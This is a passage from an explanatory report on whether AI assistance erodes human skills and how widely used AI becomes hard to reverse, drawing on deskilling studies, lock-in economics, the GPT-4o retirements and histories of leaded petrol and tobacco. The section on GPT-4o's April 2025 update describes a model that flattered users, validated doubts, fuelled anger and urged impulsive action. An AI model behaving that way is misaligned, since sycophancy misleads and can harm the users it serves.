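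The Norwegian doctors' success did not change significantly between the first and last phases. Inexperienced doctors found a growth in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it does not rule out a moderate one. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The difference between the two studies' estimates for experienced doctors is not quite statistically significant, so the studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian researchers counted only growths that doctors judged to be at least 5 mm across, so they would have missed a decline limited to detecting smaller ones.

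The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. These doctors also gained experience between their first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average. Some might have improved more if they had never used AI, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be correct if doctors search less carefully while they have AI and recover after it is permanently removed. In that case, people could abandon an AI system without a lasting loss of skill, but patients might be at greater risk on a day when it failed unexpectedly.

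The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a third study that gives further reason to doubt that doctors lose their skills. Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years after AI was introduced, and doctors who already detected many adenomas improved. Pedersen and colleagues caution that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

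If doctors' unaided performance does decline, trials could overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrived, and now find them in 34% with AI and 22% without it. A trial comparing patients examined with and without AI would show a gain of 12 percentage points, although the detection rate with AI is only six points higher than it was before AI arrived. Budzyń and his co-authors raise this possibility about existing trials, whose comparison groups may include doctors who use AI at other times.

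### Losing a skill, never learning it and trying less

Deskilling covers several problems, and a low score on a test without AI could come from any of them. They call for different remedies.

| Problem | How researchers could recognise it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A trained person has lost a skill | She scores below her own earlier level even when she tries hard | Refresher practice |
| A newcomer never learned it | He scores below earlier newcomers at the same stage | Full training |
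| A capable person is trying less | Her score recovers when she has a good reason to try | Better incentives or time away from AI |

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that recruited 1,222 people and analysed results from 1,058. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and participants tried three more problems alone. They got 57% of these right, compared with 74% for people who had no help at any point.

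That comparison was probably unfair. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but kept equally weak ones who had help from the AI. When they instead selected people by a test taken before the experiment, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%.

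Liu and colleagues also measured how often people skipped a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a sign that someone had given up. People who had used AI skipped more in all three experiments, but the difference was not significant in the second.

These results are weak evidence about whether people lose skills they have already mastered, since people don't forget fractions in ten minutes. The participants who worked alone had just practised on a series of similar problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake, while many of the others had copied answers. The experiments therefore mostly measure missed practice and reduced effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers find ordinary work unusually slow. They tested everyone immediately, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts even an hour.

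In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%. Existing differences between these participants could explain some of this gap, because people who choose to use AI in a particular way evidently differ from other people to begin with. Participants who ignored the AI got 89% right, 12 points more than the group who never had it, although both groups had worked without help.

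Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill while working with AI. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

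The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill people need to check a program written by AI. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. The assisted group finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

With 26 people per group, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The programmers also took the quiz straight after the tasks. They had been told to finish the tasks as quickly as they could, and people with more time might have learned more from the AI. But Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer tools that write code without needing a series of questions from the user.

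The design of the assistant may matter as much as whether people use one. Fan summarises an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics:

| Kind of help | Score in practice, compared with no AI | Score in a later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 that gave answers on request | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 that gave hints instead | 127% higher | No detectable loss |

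The researchers chose at random which students got hints, so differences between students cannot easily explain the result. Both versions used the same model with different instructions, so a company could cheaply switch from one to the other. In this experiment, the loss of learning could have stayed hidden, because a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were helping.

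AI can help people learn more than they would without it. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on tests taken without AI by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. But in an experiment by Barcaui with 120 students, those who could use a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test after 45 days. Fan, who also describes the first experiment, concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether AI is helping or harming learning across society.

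Even with years of records, researchers have difficulty telling learning apart from good AI-assisted work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Two users could submit equally good programs even if one was learning from AI and the other was letting it do the practice. Yao compared the website's records with entry to supervised contests that ban AI, and the pattern suggests that users who combined AI with practice were more likely to qualify. A smaller study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. In both studies people chose how to use AI, so less able or less motivated people may have relied on it more.

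People can also miss an error without having lost any skill. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which ten specialists read 60 breast scans, both with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median specialist found 71% alone but only 39% with its help. Because the specialists could find many of these cancers alone, refresher training would probably not have solved the problem. However, the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than specialists would encounter in an ordinary clinic.

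### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

An organisation can know that its staff are losing skills and still have good reasons not to prevent it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how with a mathematical model. An organisation looks for a particular kind of error using both an automated checker and human reviewers. The model measures how well they can tell faulty work from sound work by a number called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the evidence that faulty work typically produces and the evidence that sound work does. The contributions to its square add up:

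d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

Basic evidence is what people without special training could notice. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work, the share of errors they detect is

Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

The staff lose 15% of their skill each period. The organisation can replace the lost skill by having them do some of the work by hand or by training them, but both cost money. It knows that the checker will sometimes stop working, and it bears the full cost of every error that gets through. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its expected costs over time.

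Gan and Gan calculated what would happen with three checkers of different quality. Each had been working for a long time before it failed.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
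| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism. They come from numbers that Gan and Gan chose, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

The organisation lets its staff lose so much skill because that skill adds little to detection while a good checker is working. In the first row, the staff's skill contributes 5.12 to d′². With the weakest checker, that much skill raises detection from about 47% to 87%, but with the best checker it would raise detection only from about 99.1% to 99.9%. Practice costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with the best checker has much less reason to pay for it.

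The skill would still be valuable if the checker failed, but in the model a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing before the next period, and skill fades in the meantime. The organisation weighs the cost of practice now against a benefit that may be far off, and decides to rebuild the skill if it has to.

This decision is good by its own standard. Over a long history that includes many failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other misses 23.0%. Keeping the weakest checker to preserve people's skills would therefore let more errors through overall.

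Organisations that bear only part of the harm from errors have less reason to preserve the skill needed to catch them. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. The first organisation could be a company whose customers bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

A minimum standard would help. In the illustration, requiring organisations to be able to catch at least half of all errors when their checker fails would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. Organisations with the other two checkers would pay nothing extra because they already keep enough skill.

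The main result depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for instance by bringing up difficult cases that only a specialist can interpret. An organisation might sensibly pay for more training as such a tool improves. Gan and Gan also show that skill and checking can reinforce each other when the checker is weak and reviewers must keep false alarms very rare.

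### Why retraining on demand comes too late

A manager who accepted this loss of skill and planned to retrain staff if the checker failed would still face new errors while people relearned the skill. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to help. If their skill is exactly 1 when the checker fails, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training has any effect.

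To stay at or above 1 through all four periods, they have to start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The staff then have 1.235 times the required skill in the second period, 1.111 times in the third and exactly the required level in the fourth. In general, if staff keep a share q of their skill each period and training takes L periods to help, they need to start with 1 ÷ q^(L−1) times the required level. They would need 1.63 times that level with a loss of 15% per period and the same delay of four periods, and 2.58 times with a loss of 10% and a delay of ten periods.

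The reserve can be smaller if some people are already in training, or if working by hand during the failure keeps everyone in practice. Recent practice seems to matter in real jobs. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of how well they landed by hand than total flying experience. Other research suggests that pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than they keep the mental skills manual flying requires. Regulators already require recent practice from pilots and reactor operators.

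All these calculations start when everyone knows that the checker has failed. In the table, the organisation with the best checker recovers most of its lost ground within ten periods because it begins to rebuild immediately. With a slow value error, the system would keep producing plausible results, so nobody would start retraining and people's skills would continue to fade. If practice had stopped entirely and people lost 10% of their skill per period, an error that took 12 periods to notice would leave them with 28% of the skill they had when it began.

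### When people can safely drop a skill

People have been giving up skills to machines for centuries, usually with good results. Few accountants can add long columns of figures as quickly as their predecessors could, and their clients are no worse off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish colonoscopy study, describe what happened there as "skill reallocation". If AI reliably points out growths, doctors may spend less effort on scanning every image and more on examining the whole bowel and deciding how to respond to what they find. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

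Having people work without AI to preserve a skill can harm those the skill is meant to protect. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that applied everywhere, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 100 colonoscopies they performed without AI to stay in practice. The harm may be smaller, because many observational studies have found no such benefit, and doctors could practise on recordings instead.

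Gan and Gan agree that an organisation sometimes needs no human reserve, because another check may still work, the decision may be able to wait, or outside experts may arrive in time. Reviewers can also become more suspicious during a failure. In the illustration with the best checker, accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill.

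A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first misses. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 5% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.25% get past both. But if the second misses four fifths of the errors that the first misses, 4% get past both, which is little better than using one checker.

Reliance on calculators is a reassuring precedent because people can check arithmetic in several ways, and a broken calculator soon gives absurd results. The judgement that a student's essay is shallow, or that advice to a couple is one-sided, is harder to replace. People may also need one skill to learn another. Liu and colleagues point out that students have to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, so a student who leaves fractions to AI may later be unable to check much more advanced work.

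The case for dropping a skill is strong when a machine's mistakes are obvious or an independent check remains. It is weaker when the mistakes are value errors that cause harm slowly, because these may look like good performance on every automated measure, and human judgement may be the only check that does not share the error.

### A test that would take several years

Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order, so that some have used it for a long time while others are still waiting. Each team would take a test before it got the tool and at regular intervals afterwards. During each test, researchers would switch the tool off and give reviewers new cases, some with planted errors. They would count false alarms as well as missed errors, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. They would also record how much unaided work people did between tests,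 and randomly assign some teams to extra training.

The main obstacle is that a single test measures skill imprecisely. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases per person, the standard error of d′² is about 0.8. In the illustration, staff with the middle checker would lose 0.37 in one period without practice or training. If measurement error were the only source of variation, researchers would need about 75 people per group to detect that loss. After five periods the loss would be about 1.4, and six people per group would be enough. Real studies would need more because people also differ in ability. Still, waiting makes the loss much easier to detect, as long as some teams still don't have the tool.

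A few additions would separate the different kinds of deskilling:

- Researchers could offer half the participants a substantial bonus for finding errors. If the bonus restored their scores, they had been trying less.
- They could compare newcomers who trained with the tool with newcomers who trained without it, after the same time in the job.
- They could give experienced staff a month of refresher practice and test them again, to measure how quickly a lost skill returns.
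- In some tests, they could leave the tool on and make it approve planted errors. This would show whether people who could find an error alone would still find it when the tool had missed it.

The planted errors should include biased judgements as well as plain mistakes. For example, researchers could ask experienced advisers to review a set of AI answers that consistently favoured whatever the client already wanted to do. Someone who can still find a wrong figure may no longer notice this pattern.

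If experienced staff practised less for several years and their unaided scores held steady, most of the worry about them would be misplaced. If their scores fell but a few weeks of practice restored them, organisations could keep a modest reserve and retrain people when needed. The most troubling result would be newcomers who never reached their predecessors' level, because once the older staff retired, nobody in the organisation could teach the skill or tell that it was missing.

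## What makes a widely used AI system costly to reverse

An organisation whose staff can no longer work without AI will struggle to give it up, even after someone has shown that it does harm. People may also keep a system because everyone around them uses it, their employer has reorganised its work around it, they are fond of it, or the companies that profit from it have political influence. Each of these barriers makes lock-in happen sooner. But they usually make removal difficult rather than impossible, and several technologies that once looked permanent disappeared within a few years.

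### How an early lead can settle the outcome

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more valuable as more people use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that when two such technologies compete, chance events early on can commit a market to the worse one.

In the model, people arrive in random order and each chooses technology A or B once. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which A and B are AI assistants and every existing user adds one point to an assistant's value:

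| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + number of A users | 7.5 + number of B users |
| Type S | 5.5 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

If everyone used the same assistant, people would be one point better off on average with B than with A. But suppose the first person to arrive is an S, who chooses B, and the next six are all Rs, who choose A. The eighth is an S, who chooses A because they would get 11.5 points from it and 11 from B. Everyone who comes later also chooses A.

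In general, S types give up on B once A leads by five users, and R types give up on A once B leads by three. The chance that A takes the whole market is

3 ÷ (5 + 3) = 37.5%

The worse assistant therefore wins more than a third of the time, although everyone chooses sensibly.

Sometimes the worse technology wins even when chance plays no part. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 points to the next user, while B would have been worth 31 if those 90 people had chosen it.

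With the same numbers, the subsidy needed to establish B grows as A gains users. At the start, it would be enough to pay the first twenty users a total of about 63 points to make up the difference. Once A has 90 users, B needs fifty subsidised users and about 380 points. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that has lost, while large ones may drive out the winner.

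The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that someone would normally see the opportunity to profit from B. As Puffert explains their argument, a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price once it had caught on. This works only if the company knows that B will turn out better. When a popular AI system has a value error that causes harm slowly, nobody may know that an alternative is better until the popular system already has most of the users.

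An employer could measure how strong these returns are for a chatbot by asking some randomly chosen employees to switch alone to a rival, asking whole teams in other offices to switch together, and recording how much it had to pay each person to agree. If people demanded much more to switch alone, shared use would be an important part of the chatbot's value.

### Whether QWERTY is a real example

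The most famous supposed case of lock-in to an inferior technology is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) brought to economists' attention in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The typewriter inventor Christopher Latham Sholes arranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and people learned it on QWERTY from the beginning. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Because manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply and typists could not easily change their habits, the manufacturers switched to QWERTY.

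August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, according to which retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), discusses a Navy report that compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard with 18 retrained on QWERTY. The Navy study measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test to the last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which concealed much of that group's improvement. Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, seems to have conducted the experiment himself.

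A better-controlled government test in 1956 found no justification for switching. Puffert reports later estimates of Dvorak's advantage ranging from 2% to about 10%. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that QWERTY suited its first machine very well. In Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars appear next to each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

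Galbraith and Kay also point out that QWERTY still dominates even though people can now rearrange a computer keyboard with software. They take this as evidence against lock-in. It suggests that few people expect to gain much from switching. But David thought the main obstacle was typists' habits, and people who change the layout with software still have to relearn how to type.

QWERTY is therefore a poor example of a market stuck with a product much worse than it could have had. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's laboratory experiments also produced no case of people staying with an inferior product, according to their 2009 article, which is quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

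The dispute is less damaging to pessimists about AI than it looks, because it concerns a stronger claim than they need. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) deny that markets get stuck with bad choices that people could have recognised and profitably avoided. They accept that people make choices that seem right at the time but turn out to be regrettable and hard to change. They don't call this inefficient, since nobody could have known better. Lock-in around a slow value error would usually be of this kind.

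### Products that users wish did not exist

A person may use a product mainly because being the only one without it is unpleasant. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students, asking some about TikTok and others about Instagram.

They first measured how much each student would have to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Each student in effect names the lowest payment she would accept, and a random draw then sets the offer. If the offer is at least as high as her minimum, she deactivates and receives the full offer; otherwise she keeps her account. This gives her a reason to state her true minimum. If she would accept $50 but asks for $70, she misses out on a $60 offer she would have taken.

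The researchers then told students that they would carry out a much larger deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the university's students. They asked how much each student would want to be paid to quit if all the other participants were also being paid to quit. Finally, they asked whether each student would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all participants deactivate, including herself.

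| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to quit when the others are quitting too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Share who would be better off if nobody had it | 64% | 48% |

The answers are consistent with each other if other people's use makes life worse for anyone who abstains. The average TikTok user values a month on the app with everyone else at $59 more than a month off it alone, and a month with everyone off it at $28 more still. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $87 worse than nobody having it. For Instagram, the difference is $57. Students without accounts would also pay for others to quit, an average of $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

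Students put the chance of the large deactivation at only about 45% for Instagram, so some may have answered carelessly. But those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more to make it happen. Students also placed a large positive value on the existence of map apps, so the wording of the questions didn't lead everyone to the same answer. The sample consisted of students, and going four weeks without an app differs from living in a world where it doesn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 with the same main conclusion.

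In a trap like this, a company that looked only at how many users left would wrongly conclude that its users were satisfied. Giving each user an off switch would achieve little. But the trap is easier to escape than users' behaviour suggests, because many would welcome a rule that applied to all users at once.

### When a firm has reorganised around a system

A business can also become dependent on a system that none of its customers or competitors use. Suppose an insurer with 100 claims handlers introduces an AI system and stops replacing handlers who leave, and 15% of those remaining leave each year. To go back to the old way of working, it would have to hire 15 people after one year and 56 after five. If recruiting and training each person costs $40,000, the cost of going back rises from $600,000 to more than $2.2 million.

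The insurer's records may also tie it to the system. Many AI tools search documents by converting each one into a long list of numbers. One model's numbers generally don't work with another model, so changing models means converting the whole archive again. Staff may also have spent months adjusting instructions to one model's quirks, and a contract may have years to run.

AI companies already make allowances for the difficulty of replacing a model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives organisations whose workflows rely on an older model a limited period to keep using it. This suggests that most organisations can change models within months, with some inconvenience. But it is little evidence of how hard it would be to do without any such model, which is what matters if every supplier's model has the same value error. For example, a firm worried about flattery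 gains nothing by switching to another supplier that trains its chatbot on the same kind of ratings.

Older industries show how contracts and legal rights can prolong this kind of dependence. Puffert describes the small coal wagons that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. Mines owned many of them, and the law required railways either to carry them at fixed rates or to compensate the owners. One historian estimated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and it could not get rid of wagons it did not own. They disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Another historian has defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, though few customers seem to have benefited.

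A firm could measure its dependence on the system by having a few randomly chosen offices work without it for a week every year and recording the delays, errors and extra cost. If these rose every year, the firm would see lock-in approaching while it could still act.

### Two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o

OpenAI has changed or withdrawn its chatbot model GPT-4o several times, which makes it possible to compare undoing a new feature with removing something people are used to.

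On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collected feedback.

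The model itself was harder to remove. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. Users had had GPT-4o for about fifteen months, and many protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had become attached to it, and that OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers. In a post on 29 January, OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

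The same post announced a second retirement, for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the retirement went ahead on that date. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* let business and university customers keep using the model until 3 April in customised chatbots they had built. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface.

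When OpenAI withdrew the April update, users got back a version they had been using a few days earlier, and hardly anyone had had time to grow attached to the new one. In August they lost a model that had become part of their routines. Their attachment delayed its removal by about six months but did not prevent it. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people cared, because OpenAI had restricted the model to paying subscribers, who had to select it themselves. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was several hundred thousand people.

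The comparison is limited because OpenAI did not present either retirement as the correction of a harm, and it had a newer model to offer each time. People might fight harder to keep a chatbot if its replacement were less agreeable, or if there were no replacement.

Researchers could measure attachment by randomly assigning new users to one of two equally capable chatbots for a week, a month or a year, then asking how much they would want to be paid to switch to the other. If that amount kept rising with time, even among users who could not tell the two apart in a blind test, habit alone would be a barrier to correction.

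### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of users

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a new rule about feeds would cost one company $300 million a year and be worth $5 a year to each of 100 million users. The users would gain $500 million a year in total, more than the company would lose. Reducing the chance that the rule is in force for a year by one percentage point is worth $3 million to the company. A user who spends an evening campaigning for the rule can gain at most $5 a year, and she gets that anyway if others campaign successfully, so most users do nothing.

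Olson thought large groups organise mainly when members get something extra for joining, such as insurance, or when someone can compel them to join. Diffuse harm makes organising even harder, because people won't campaign against a loss they haven't noticed.

AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict AI regulation. Meta set up its own committee soon afterwards. But the industry doesn't always get the laws it wants. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that much of the industry had wanted. Large donors also disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic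 gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

TikTok shows how users can make a system harder to remove. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. TikTok, which said it had 170 million American users, was offline for less than a day. The president then repeatedly postponed enforcement until a mostly American-owned joint venture took over the business in January 2026. The law was about Chinese ownership rather than harm from the feed, and the delay also had diplomatic reasons. Even so, a ban that passed with large majorities proved very hard to enforce against an app that so many voters used every day.

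Researchers could test how far political resistance grows with adoption by comparing how often proposed rules of similar cost pass when a product is new and when most people use it. They would have to account for legislators proposing more rules once a product is popular.

### Expensive is not the same as irreversible

A change is irreversible if no amount of money or effort would bring back the earlier state. Liebowitz and Margolis note that an extinct species of turtle will not reappear when its shells become useful again, but people who gave up cars with big engines can buy them again if they regret it. Most dependence on technology can likewise be reversed with enough money or effort.

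A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

For everything else, the question is whether change is worth the cost. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an online essay, switching is worthwhile if the present value of the future gains exceeds the cost. Puffert reports that converting Spain's unusual railway gauge to the European standard would cost an estimated $5 billion. At a discount rate of 5%, conversion would be worthwhile if it brought benefits of more than $250 million a year forever, but nobody can yet make the same calculation for a recommendation feed.

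Railways have often switched gauges despite the cost. North America had six widely used gauges in the 1870s but soon settled on one when people wanted to send goods across the continent. Computing has changed even faster. Newspapers in the 1990s cited Microsoft's DOS operating system as an example of lock-in, but in 1996 Reason magazine reported that almost nobody used it any more. DOS had itself displaced an earlier system, CP/M.

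Dominant social networks have also been displaced. In February 2007 a *Guardian* columnist asked whether Myspace would ever lose its monopoly, and Facebook overtook it in the United States about two years later. The Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook's victory as an example of increasing returns, but it is an equally good example of a leader losing despite them.

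These cases suggest that widely used products can be replaced, but they give less reason to expect that value errors will be corrected. Windows beat DOS partly because people could keep their old computers, and Facebook beat Myspace by offering things that users noticed and liked. Neither Microsoft nor Facebook had to persuade people to accept a less enjoyable product for a benefit that would take years to appear, as correcting a value error might require. A replacement can also have value errors of its own, as when Facebook later ranked its feed by engagement.

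### Whether chatbots will be easier to replace than feeds

There are reasons to expect that they will be. A chatbot is useful to someone whose friends don't have one, and anyone who can write a question to one chatbot can write it to another. But a chatbot that remembers years of conversations would be harder to leave, and firms are building these models into far more of their work than they ever did with feeds. Four measurements would help to decide:

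| What to measure | Easier to replace than feeds if | Harder to replace than feeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to give up chatbots alone and together, as in the TikTok study | Users value the product's existence, as they do with maps | Users would pay for everyone to stop, but not stop alone |
| Switching when a rival becomes clearly better | Many users move within months | Most stay, especially those with long histories |
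| The same, after users can take their saved history with them | Switching hardly changes, because history was not holding them | Switching is still rare, because attachment or habit is holding them |
| The cost to firms of a month without any AI model | It stays level as use grows | It rises every year |

For the first row, if chatbots proved to be like maps, users would not be in the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found, but they would have a good reason to oppose a ban. The last row matters most for errors that all the leading models share. Firms that can change suppliers in a weekend would appear free of lock-in on every test of competition, but might be unable to operate for a month without any supplier.

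## Whether institutions have corrected diffuse harms in time

Societies have corrected several diffuse harms even after whole industries depended on the products that caused them, which supports optimists who expect governments, courts and the press to catch up with slow harms from AI. But in three well-known cases, the first binding rules came 4 to 51 years after the first credible warning, and much of the damage done in the meantime was permanent. Governments have responded faster to social media than to leaded petrol, although researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does.

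### Leaded petrol, cigarettes and the ozone layer

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor collect histories of hazards that people might have dealt with sooner. The hazards include leaded petrol, tobacco and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in old refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer.

| | Leaded petrol | Cigarettes | CFCs |
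|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1923 | 1880s, when machines began to make them | 1928 |
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1950 | 1974 |
| Accepted attribution | 1970s | 1962–64 | 1987–88 |
| First binding action | 1973: American limits on lead in petrol | 1965: British ban on television advertising, American law on warning labels | 1978: American ban on most aerosol uses; 1987: Montreal Protocol |
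| Damage that remained | Permanent harm to exposed children, lead in soil | About seven million deaths a year | A thinner ozone layer until the 2050s or later |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. German researchers linked smoking to lung cancer before the Second World War, but few doctors elsewhere took notice until 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a British study of 709 lung cancer patients and 709 other patients. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 without it, which implies that smoking multiplied the risk by about 14. An effect that large was easy to detect once researchers looked for it, yet American tobacco companies publicly disputed it for decades afterwards.

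Leaded petrol and CFCs were both on the market for about fifty years before the first binding rule. People were warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but nobody suspected CFCs for most of those fifty years. After the warning about CFCs, the United States acted within four years and other countries within thirteen, so the response looks like a success when measured from that warning.

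### How leaded petrol outlasted its warnings

By 1922, several people had foreseen the harm from lead in petrol, which David Collingridge used as an example of trouble that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how General Motors adopted tetraethyl lead to stop its engines from knocking. The chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about this, its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the company had considered the matter seriously but had no experimental data.

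After about a dozen workers died making the lead additive for petrol, the Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the additive's maker, the Ethyl Corporation, answered that 27 months of public use should already have produced some poisonings if there were any danger.

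A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. None had been exposed for more than three years. If half of them served as the comparison group, the study could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.36 standard deviations or more. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it said that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep investigating.

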